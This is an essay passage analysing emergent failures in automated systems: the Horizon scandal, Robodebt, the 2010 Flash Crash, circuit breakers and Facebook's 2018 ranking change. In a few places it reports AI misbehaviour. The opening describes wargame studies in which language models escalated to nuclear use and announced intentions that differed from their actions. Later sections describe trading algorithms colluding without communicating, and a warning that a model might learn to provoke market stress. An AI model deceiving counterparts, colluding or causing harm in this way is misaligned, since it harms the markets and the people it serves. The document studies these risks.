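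In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models by having each one play all eight fictional nations in a 14-day simulation. The nations could take actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, even when the simulation began without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the additional training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm.

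In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn a model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it knew the game would end at a fixed point.

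The effect of the deadline is the result that most closely matches the history of false alarms, in which the shortage of time did the most to increase fear. The headline figure calls for more caution because there were only twenty-one games, the rules set up a contest between rivals, and the models played only against other models. It therefore cannot show that a model is more aggressive than a person in the same position. Both studies also tested models as heads of state, a role that no nuclear power has proposed to give them. Neither study tested a more likely use, which is summarising warning data for a duty officer who has a few minutes to decide.

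## The Post Office Horizon system and institutional suspicion

Unlike officers in the American warning centres, who could check a false alarm against unaffected sensors, the people who ran Britain's post offices had no second source to consult when their accounts went wrong. Most were self-employed subpostmasters, often shopkeepers with a post office counter, who worked under contract to the state-owned Post Office. In September 1999 the Post Office began installing a computerised accounting system called Horizon, supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu, and by early 2002 every branch was using it.

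The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimated that UK courts had convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon evidence. Many hundreds of those convictions were wrong. The Post Office also held many thousands of people responsible for losses that never happened.

### How a software fault became a debt

Clerks entered each sale, payment and delivery of cash at a counter terminal. Horizon used these entries and the previous balance to work out how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock, and if the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. This calculation could not distinguish stolen cash from a false entry in the accounts.

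A fault at Dalmellington in Scotland, which the High Court examined in its 2019 judgment on Horizon, shows how a false entry could arise. In 2015 the subpostmistress was moving £8,000 from her main branch to a smaller outreach branch. She recorded the arrival of the cash, but the screen failed to close, and each further press of the key recorded the same delivery again. Horizon ended up with four deliveries:

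Cash recorded: 4 × £8,000 = £32,000

Cash delivered: £8,000

Apparent shortfall: £32,000 − £8,000 = £24,000

Fujitsu then found more than a hundred similar duplications going back to 2010. An accountant could spot this kind of error because the sending branch had recorded only one delivery. A false entry with no counterpart elsewhere would have been much harder to find.

From 2005, a subpostmaster had to pay any shortfall or accept it as a debt to the Post Office before starting the next trading period. Horizon had no on-screen option to dispute the figure, so anyone who disagreed had to ring a helpline. Some people who could not pay committed false accounting, a criminal offence, by declaring cash they did not have so that they could open the next morning.

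Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000, which doubled as she followed the instructions. The Post Office charged her with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. To avoid prison, she pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

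### Suspicion before and after the rollout

Before it had Horizon, the Post Office already employed investigators, prosecuted people and pursued subpostmasters for losses. Its standard contract of 1994 made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused. An organisation with cash in thousands of shops will have some theft, so these arrangements do not prove that the Post Office was unreasonably suspicious.

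Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, may provide better evidence. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that Parliament's Business and Trade Committee had seen new evidence of faults in Capture and feared that the miscarriages of justice went further than previously thought. If investigators were already blaming people for software errors in the 1990s, the habit of doing so came before Horizon. The Capture cases would not show how investigators treated subpostmasters who kept their accounts on paper.

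The attitude is easier to document in later years. In a 2009 email that the Inquiry examined, the Post Office's managing director suggested that "subbies with their hand in the till choose to blame the technology". Anyone who believed this could take a rise in shortfalls as a sign that the new system was catching thieves.

Prosecution figures are a limited test of whether Horizon amplified the Post Office's suspicion. The Post Office used Horizon data to prosecute people in England and Wales from 2000 until the autumn of 2013. Over those 14 years, 1,000 convictions would average about 70 a year, a slight overestimate because the total includes Scotland and Northern Ireland, where prosecutions continued for longer. There were no such convictions before 1999 because there was no Horizon data to use. The right comparison would be with all prosecutions over branch shortfalls in the 1990s, though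 even an increase from that level could partly reflect better detection of real theft.

The case for calling this amplification therefore rests on how Horizon worked. It generated false shortfalls in branches across the country and gave investigators an exact sum for each one. This multiplied the harm that an existing habit of suspicion could do, but the conviction totals cannot show by how much.

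### How contract and law connected the parts

The liability clause made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their assistants, but for other losses only if these resulted from the subpostmaster's own negligence, carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office treated a shortfall as sufficient proof of fault and left the subpostmaster to find another explanation. The High Court rejected this reading of the clause in 2019, nearly twenty years after the Horizon rollout began.

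In England and Wales, the Post Office investigated and prosecuted cases in which it was also the alleged victim, so a disputed debt could become a criminal case without any outside body reviewing the evidence first. This made wrongful prosecutions easier, but they also happened in Scotland and Northern Ireland, where public prosecutors decided whether to prosecute and relied on Horizon data too.

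The courts might have stopped these cases, but the rules on computer evidence changed during the rollout. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history. Under section 69 of a 1984 law, anyone relying on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the output's accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and from 2000 the courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working unless there was evidence otherwise.

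The defence could in theory rebut the presumption. *The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, describes the threshold as low and says that after a successful challenge the prosecution must prove the evidence reliable to the criminal standard. But the defendant needs some basis for the challenge, and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. A subpostmaster usually had only a printout that they believed was wrong.

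The presumption also makes it easy to confuse a system that is usually right with one that is right in a disputed case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and a fault creates a serious false shortfall once in every 1,000 balances. The system avoids such errors 99.9 per cent of the time, but over 120,000 balances a year it still produces 120 false shortfalls. If theft causes another 120 serious shortfalls, half of the people under suspicion are innocent. A court can infer little about guilt from Horizon's overall reliability unless it also knows how common theft is.

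Many cases never reached a trial about the computer. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry heard evidence that prosecutors often charged people with both theft and false accounting. A lawyer would have warned that a theft conviction probably meant immediate imprisonment, while pleading guilty to false accounting would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. A frightened defendant with no record of Horizon's faults had good reason to plead guilty to false accounting. The Post Office then had another conviction without needing to defend the software.

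The prosecution's case also relied on the assumption that only the subpostmaster and staff could change a branch's accounts, so an unexplained entry pointed to one of them. But the High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu employees could insert, alter or delete transaction data without the subpostmaster knowing, and that some inserted entries would look as though they had come from the branch. The Post Office had publicly denied that this was possible. Even if this access caused few shortfalls, its existence would have given a defendant grounds to question the records.

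Managers also wanted to protect Horizon's reputation. After a jury convicted the subpostmistress Seema Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer wrote of hoping to deter others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". An internal report that August had advised against an independent review, warning that the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court, that any sign of doubt would halt prosecutions, and that a review would raise questions about people already in prison. This was a feedback loop, since each conviction made Horizon look reliable and gave managers more to lose by finding out whether it was.

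These links amounted to tight coupling, even though the Post Office and the courts had years in which to stop. A stock-market failure, by comparison, can unfold in seconds. The process had no point at which a subpostmaster's doubt could hold it up. The software fault led to a debt, the debt to an investigation, and the investigation often to a guilty plea. Throughout, the contract and the presumption repeatedly left the accused to prove the computer wrong.

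Probably no single element would have been enough to cause wrongful convictions on this scale. If subpostmasters had had an ordinary right to dispute shortfalls, the bugs would have been an accounting nuisance. If the software had been accurate, the same contract would have caught mostly real losses. The legal presumption that computers work correctly has applied to all kinds of computer evidence without producing another known disaster of this size, although there may be unknown ones. This reasoning is counterfactual, and the Scottish cases show that removing one element would not always have helped.

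### The warnings

People identified most of the contributing problems early. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses and gains. Subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as it arrived. An independent computer expert criticised the system in 2004 in a civil case over a Lancashire branch, and the Post Office settled.

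According to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, the computer specialists Stephen Castell, Alistair Kelman and Richard Sizer gave a more general warning in the 1990s, stressing the need for evidence that a system was properly developed and managed. They distinguished reliable hardware from software, whose quality varies enormously. The article says the Law Commission quoted them selectively and treated complex systems as simple machines that either worked or were obviously broken. The article's author is a committed critic of the Commission, but the distinction is sound, since a faulty Horizon terminal could sell stamps correctly and still get the accounts wrong.

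By 2009 outsiders could see the combination. That May, Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, according to its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The same year, Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster from north Wales, and others formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Members of Parliament took up the subpostmasters' cases, and in 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate.

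The warnings failed partly because they came from the people under suspicion. The Post Office heard complaints about Horizon as thieves' excuses, so more complaints did not make it less suspicious. Helpline staff also told many callers that nobody else was having problems, which kept the complaints from being recognised as a pattern. Later, managers had criminal convictions and a commercial interest to defend, which is close to what Merton meant by the immediacy of interest.

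Nobody who gave an early warning seems to have predicted some thousand convictions. The Fujitsu engineers knew that Horizon could show false balances, and the computer specialists knew that courts might trust bad software. To predict the convictions, someone would have had to combine this knowledge with knowledge of the contract and the Post Office's prosecution practice. Few people did, but the outcome was foreseeable because the information existed by the early 2000s.

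### Concealment as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation, supported by strong evidence, is that people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew the truth and hid it. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known about the errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In its July 2025 volume, the inquiry blames individuals as well as the two institutions, but it leaves the detailed evidence about what people knew to a later volume. The inquiry cannot rule on criminal or civil liability.

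The Post Office's conduct after 2013 is the hardest to describe as an accident. In July 2013 a barrister advising it warned that a Fujitsu expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. Prosecutions stopped soon afterwards, but the Post Office did not pass the advice on to the people it had already convicted. In 2015 it dismissed Second Sight, and according to Computer Weekly its top lawyer sent the magazine a threatening letter around the same time. It then spent more than £100 million fighting a group action by about 555 claimants and lost on the main issues in 2019.

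Police are still investigating. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that they have 53 people of interest and have interviewed 13 of them under caution. The police aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028 but say this could slip by up to five years unless the number of investigators doubles.

Concealment is only part of the explanation. A manager's lie about software could not by itself make a subpostmaster pay a debt or persuade a judge to accept a printout. Concealment also does not easily explain why the same thing happened for over a decade under changing managers, two versions of the system, and different prosecutors in different parts of the country. The legal commentator David Allen Green adds in *Computer says guilty* (2023) that failures in the law make the decision-makers more culpable, because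 they knew or should have known how harsh the rules were and prosecuted anyway.

The Horizon scandal was only partly an emergent failure. Perrow would not have called it a system accident, because too few of the people in charge were trying to play safe. Engineers found the bugs by examining Horizon alone, but they could not have predicted the mass convictions that way, because those also depended on the contract and the courts. In the early years, the interaction between the software, the contract and the courts explains the harm better than any known plan does. By 2013 at the latest, concealment was a large part of the reason the harm continued.

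Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, produced false debts without a software bug. Officials divided a welfare recipient's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The government then expected the recipient to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 as neither fair nor legal. Like Horizon, it combined official suspicion, automation and a reversed burden of proof. But Robodebt's central flaw was a deliberate policy choice, so it is a weaker example of emergent failure.

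### Redress and reform

The financial damage extended well beyond the people who were convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands of subpostmasters and ended many of their contracts, and some who had repeatedly paid off shortfalls resigned because they could not afford to pay any more. By mid-2025 there were about 10,000 eligible claimants for compensation. Between 50 and 60 people are known to have been prosecuted but not convicted, and many of them still faced hostility from their neighbours.

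Families told the Post Office that 13 people, six of them former subpostmasters, had taken their own lives because of false shortfalls. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry could not establish the cause of each death but considered the connection a real possibility. At least 59 others said they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

Redress has been slow. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams spoke of "egregious delays" and said there should never have been four separate compensation schemes. By then, courts had quashed 111 convictions. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to quash convictions in bulk, and The Justice Gap reports that it cleared 611 people. By 31 January 2026, claimants had received about £1.44 billion, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Fujitsu had accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had paid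 nothing.

Most of the 19 recommendations in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's first volume concern these schemes. One would create a permanent public body to run future compensation programmes, so that victims no longer have to apply to the organisation that harmed them. The Cabinet Office has tracked progress on a public dashboard since March 2026.

The presumption about computers has outlasted the prosecutions. The Law Gazette reports that nine experts warned the government about it in November 2020, after a junior justice minister asked for their advice. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on changing the rule. But Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, written after the Inquiry's July volume, still described the rule as current law and called for urgent reform.

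It is hard to decide which computer evidence should need proof of reliability. Computers now produce evidence in a large share of criminal cases, and a full technical examination in every speeding case could overwhelm the courts. The ministry's proposal would require proof for accounting programs, fraud detection software and AI, but not for text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. This would have covered Horizon, but it is less obvious why a breathalyser, which also calculates its result with software, should still be presumed reliable.

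## The 2010 Flash Crash and automated trading

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in less than half an hour. Unlike the Post Office, investors had almost no time to react, because computers were placing so many of the orders.

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share trading. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use such contracts to bet on a change in share prices, or insure against one, without trading the shares themselves. One E-mini was then worth about $55,000.

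### From 2:32 to 3:08

Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the markets. By 2:00 p.m. in New York, the S&P 500 was 1.78 per cent below its previous close, according to preliminary slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010). At 2:32 a mutual fund company, identified by Fortune (2015) as Waddell & Reed Financial, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

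High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were among the first to buy the E-minis. Other early buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares in S&P 500 companies, which spread the fall to the stock market.

By 2:41 the fast traders held about as many contracts as they were willing to, and over the next few minutes they sold some 2,000 of them. The price of the E-mini fell more than 5 per cent between 2:41 and 2:45:27. In the last 14 seconds of that period, fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts to one another, which the CFTC and SEC compared to a game of hot potato.

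At 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The mutual fund's program had been selling an average of about 2,600 a minute, enough to use up those orders in less than half a minute. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. After the market reopened, the price steadied and began to rise.

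Individual shares had no such pause. Many firms that normally buy and sell them had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so sellers found few buyers. Some shares traded for a cent, because the only bids left were placeholders that dealers had posted to meet a requirement to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

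### How the volume rule fed on itself

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post published the day after the regulators' report, identifies the central mechanism as a feedback loop in which the fund's selling raised trading volume and higher volume made the program sell faster. The post does not calculate how strong this loop was, but a simple model shows what its strength depends on.

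Suppose F contracts would trade each minute without the program, and each contract the program sells changes hands n times, counting the first sale. If last minute's volume was V, the program now sells 0.09V, and the new volume is F + 0.09nV. Volume settles where

V = F + 0.09nV, so V = F/(1 − 0.09n).

| Times each contract changes hands (n) | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute |
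|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1F | 0.10F |
| 5 | 1.8F | 0.16F |
| 10 | 10F | 0.90F |
| 12 | no limit | no limit |

The values of n are invented, but the program did use the 9 per cent figure. If every contract goes straight to a long-term investor, the rule is harmless. If fast traders pass each contract around ten times, the program sells nine times as much per minute as in the first case, although no additional investor wants to buy. The loop's gain is 0.09n. When n is slightly above 11, the gain reaches 1 and the formula has no limit.

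The regulators' figures suggest how misleading the volume had become. Under the 9 per cent rule, 27,000 traded contracts would justify selling up to about 2,400 more, although the fast traders had just added only about 200 to their holdings. Volume is usually a workable proxy for the market's ability to absorb a sale because busy markets tend to have many buyers, but that afternoon much of the activity came from traders trying to sell what they had just bought.

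However, the loop cannot explain the whole crash. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt and the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, so it was selling more than twice as fast while prices were recovering. The main difference was that buyers had returned after the halt. Fast selling caused a crash only when too few people were willing to hold what the program sold.

### Why each program made sense

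The wish to profit from speed is older than computers. In 1850 Paul Reuter, founder of the Reuters news agency, used pigeons to carry share prices between Brussels and Aachen. The fear of being the last to leave a falling market is also old. On 24 October 1929, panicked investors sold shares while the ticker that reported prices was running hours late. Computers amplified both traits by letting firms act on them in milliseconds and in several markets at once.

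Haste is less evident in the fund's decision. In the 12 months before the crash, the same company had made a sale at least as large over more than five hours, using people as well as several programs that took account of price and time. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The fund chose a program with no limit on its speed, but there is no evidence that anyone there wanted to finish so quickly.

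Selling a fixed share of volume is a common way to avoid overwhelming a market, and it would have slowed the sale if trading volume had fallen. A fast trader makes a tiny profit on each trade, so a large holding in a falling market can wipe out many days' earnings. Arbitrage normally keeps related prices in line. A dealer who sees a share lose half its value in a minute has good reason to suspect an error and stop trading, since the exchange may later cancel the trades. To limit their losses, many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level.

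Each of these programs would probably have passed a test in an ordinary market, except perhaps the fund's, which an examiner might have rejected for ignoring price. The crash is therefore a clearer example of emergent failure than Horizon, where the software had bugs. The fund's program sold more as the fast traders reached their limits, arbitrage spread the fall to shares, and the dealers' precautions removed the buyers who would have cushioned it.

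Researchers, regulators and exchanges knew of the general danger before the crash. Huang and Wang published a model in 2008 in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms dealers and causes a crash without any bad news. The Chicago exchange had installed its automatic halt to stop cascades of stop-loss orders. In January 2010 the SEC asked the public how high-frequency traders might behave under stress. But nobody is known to have predicted that a volume-based sale would combine with hot-potato trading in this way.

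### What the fast traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, first circulated in 2010 and published in 2017, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every completed E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and how large a position it built up. Sixteen accounts qualified as high-frequency traders. On average, about 15 of them were active on each of the three days before the crash, and they accounted for 34 per cent of all trading on those days.

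The researchers then measured how the fast traders' holdings moved with the price from second to second on the earlier days, and found no statistically significant change in that relationship during the fall. Slower intermediaries, who also bought and sold throughout the day, did change their pattern. This counts against the idea that the fast traders panicked or switched to a more dangerous strategy.

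The study also shows that fast traders and other intermediaries could absorb little of the selling. During the fall, large investors who were net sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than those who were net buyers bought. Fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and other intermediaries never more than 1,500. Most of the excess went to other traders, some of whom were probably arbitrageurs selling shares at the same time.

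Yet the fast traders could do harm even when they behaved as usual. On ordinary days they made about 34 per cent of the purchases that accepted a standing offer to sell, but almost 58 per cent of those among the last 100 contracts sold before the price rose. They were buying just before rises and selling just before falls, so the price then moved against slower traders. They traded in a similar pattern on 6 May, when few buyers were left to soften its effects.

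In the December 2010 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues thought fast traders had probably made the fall worse. By the May 2014 draft, they said that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the published abstract, they report only that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. These statements are compatible because the same trading rule can do more damage when the market changes. The team also says that its comparison of holdings and prices does not establish causes.

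Menkveld and Yueshen, whose work Kirilenko and colleagues summarise, argue that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of abnormal trading in the hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was fragile well before 2:32. The market-data firm Nanex disputed that the mutual fund had sold aggressively, claiming that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were of that kind and the other half were orders to sell at the market price.

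### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in Hounslow, west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. Regulators quoted in City A.M.'s *British trader Navinder Singh Sarao arrested and charged over 2010 “flash crash”* said he had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six exceptionally large sell orders at once. These made it look as though many people wanted to sell, which could push the price down and let him profit from the movement.

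The American government said Sarao had made almost $900,000 on the day of the crash, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. His case also revealed a gap in the earlier study by Kirilenko and colleagues, which covered only completed trades and so could not measure the effect of the orders he had cancelled.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted manipulating the E-mini market from at least January 2009 to April 2014, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. His responsibility for the crash is much less certain. In *Release Number 7156-15* (2015), the CFTC accused him only of contributing to the market conditions that led to it. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said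 that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

Two facts weigh against treating him as the main cause. He used deceptive orders for years without setting off another crash of this kind, and prosecutors themselves said he had cancelled that day's layered orders by 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Those orders could still have made the market more fragile by discouraging buyers.

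The regulators' explanation is probably the best of the three, if the mutual fund's sale is treated as a trigger and not a sufficient cause. It accounts for the timing of the crash and its spread to individual shares, and Kirilenko's data explain why the usual buyers could not absorb the sale. Sarao's fraud probably added to the shortage of buyers, but it is hard to say how much.

### Circuit breakers

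A circuit breaker is a rule that stops or restricts trading after a large price movement. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by almost 23 per cent in a day. In 2010 the Dow had to fall by 10 per cent to trigger the first halt. During the Flash Crash it was down about 9.2 per cent at its lowest point, so trading continued.

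Since 2013, the thresholds for halting the whole market have been falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes, unless they are reached near the end of the day, and the third closes the market until the next day. The S&P 500 fell 8.58 per cent at its worst point on 6 May, so the 7 per cent threshold would have stopped trading. Regulators also banned placeholder quotes and set moving price limits for individual shares. If trading in a share stays at its limit for 15 seconds, every exchange halts trading in that share for five minutes.

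The limits for individual shares triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products on 24 August 2015, according to SEC staff. Most exchange-traded products are funds that own a basket of assets and trade like a share. Arbitrageurs could not tell what a fund was worth when trading in some of its assets was halted or had not yet opened. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings. The halts probably prevented trades at absurd prices, but they also made it harder for buyers to correct the funds' prices.

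The market-wide breakers performed better in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered the 7 per cent halt on four days. Each time, trading resumed and the market did not fall to the next threshold. An industry working group concluded that the system had worked as intended. This is encouraging, but nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

China's experience shows that a badly designed circuit breaker can amplify investors' fear of being the last to sell. In January 2016, its exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes if prices fell 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if they fell 7 per cent. On 7 January, the fourth trading day under the new rules, prices fell 5 per cent soon after the opening. When trading resumed, investors could sell only until the fall reached 7 per cent, and the market hit that limit within minutes. The authorities suspended the system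 that night.

A circuit breaker in one market also does not protect another market that lacks one. In October 2014, prices of American government bonds jumped and then fell back within minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal".

### Similar models and the risk of herding

Most of the programs involved in 2010 followed rules that people had written. Newer systems can learn trading strategies from data, and language models can summarise company news or suggest trades. Regulators worry that firms relying on similar systems will all buy or sell at the same moment, even if each firm has tested its own system thoroughly.

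In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that AI could make markets more efficient, but that more advanced trading strategies could also lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and react to a shock in the same way, amplifying it. The committee also raised the possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It did not claim that AI had already caused a crash.

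In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed correlated trading among the main risks of AI. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the technology and lacked good data on which firms were using which AI systems. Regulators cannot estimate the risk of correlated trading without knowing how many firms depend on the same models or suppliers. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British authorities' approach as too passive and called for AI-specific stress tests.

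*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses hypothetical scenarios to study how learning systems affect one another. In one, trading agents in an electricity market herd together or collude. Such scenarios help identify possible failures but do not show how often they occur. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents during the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 provides direct evidence from outside finance.

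### Collusion without an agreement

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether trading algorithms would compete with one another. In their simulated market, a few algorithms received private information about an asset's value and traded repeatedly. Each learned by trial and error which orders were profitable. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

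A trader who knows that an asset is underpriced wants to buy it, but a large order pushes the price up and reveals the information to others. If all the informed traders keep their orders small, the price moves less and they earn more in total. This restraint would normally break down, because any one of them could earn more for a while by ordering more. The algorithms still learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under competition, while prices became less informative for everyone else.

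The researchers found two ways this could happen. One occurred in markets with little random trading, where prices did not respond strongly to information. In these markets, an unusual price movement showed that somebody had placed a larger order. The algorithms learned to respond by trading aggressively, which made placing a larger order unprofitable. Economists have long known that human cartels can work the same way.

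The second route, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", needs no such retaliation. Suppose an aggressive strategy earns 10 on average and a cautious one earns 7. After some bad luck, an algorithm estimates the aggressive strategy at 4, so it switches to the cautious one and rarely tries the aggressive one again. If good luck had raised the estimate to 15, the algorithm would have kept using the aggressive strategy and corrected the error. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. Because bad luck affects aggressive strategies more in a noisy market, all the algorithms gradually become more cautious and earn collusive profits.

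This is a problem for competition law, which usually depends on finding an agreement or some communication between firms. It also fits poorly with the theory of amplification, because the technology seems to have contributed something of its own. The people who build the algorithms want profit, but in the second case the collusion comes from a flaw in how the algorithms learn.

A simulation with a few algorithms in a stable environment is much simpler than a stock exchange, where many firms compete and conditions change constantly. The best evidence from a real market comes from a study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu of German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only when both had adopted them. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing behaviour, so the result is strong circumstantial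 evidence rather than proof.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Firms might try to avoid herding by buying AI models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) tested how much protection this gives, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If models picked their wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time.

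Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Similar training data may explain this, or some wrong answers may be more tempting, which would lead people to agree on them too. The study did not test whether funds using these models would make the same trades, and a fund can add its own data and limits.

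The result matters most where a firm uses one model to check another. Suppose that each of two models misreads a company's accounts in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same company in 1 per cent of cases. If the second model misreads half of the companies that the first misreads, both will be wrong in 5 per cent. A bank that wants the protection that independent sensors gave the nuclear warning centres needs a check that uses different evidence, such as the company's cash balances, because a model from another supplier may repeat the first one's mistake.

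## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and political hostility

In January 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by how many "meaningful social interactions" they were likely to produce. Its formula gave the most points to long comments and to reshares with a message attached, whether people were congratulating one another or quarrelling. This measure had a weakness similar to that of trading volume during the Flash Crash, which was a poor guide to how many investors wanted to buy. Outsiders know about the formula mainly from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021.

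### How a ranked feed works

A ranked feed orders posts by score, whereas a chronological feed puts the newest first. To calculate a post's score, software estimates how likely a particular user is to like, share or comment on it, multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Facebook's system could use more than 10,000 signals to make these estimates, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The estimates differed from user to user, but Facebook chose the weights based on which reactions it thought mattered most.

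When Facebook announced the 2018 change, Adam Mosseri, then head of its News Feed, said the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) and *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) later reported the ranking weights. The two accounts differ only on replies to event invitations, which one lists at 15 points and the other at 30.

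The table applies the weights to two invented posts that each reach 1,000 people. One announces that a village charity has met its fundraising target, and the other accuses a local politician of lying. The real ranking was more complicated because it used predictions for each user and many other signals.

| Interaction | Points each | Charity post | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 likes: 200 | 30 likes: 30 |
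| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10 hearts: 50 | 40 angry faces: 200 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | none: 0 | 5 reshares: 25 |
| Comment of at least five different words | 30 | 4 comments: 120 | 20 comments: 600 |
| Total | | 214 interactions: 370 | 95 interactions: 855 |

The accusation gets more than twice as many points as the charity post from fewer than half as many interactions. The comments matter more to this result than the angry emoji, which later became notorious. If the emoji were worth zero points, the accusation would still lead by 655 points to 370.

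Facebook reduced the points for interactions between people who were not close. It multiplied them by 0.5 if the people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. Suppose the charity's supporters are all friends of the person who posted. The accusation then scores about 257 and ranks below the charity post if the people arguing under it are strangers, but it scores about 428 and still ranks above the charity post if they belong to the same group.

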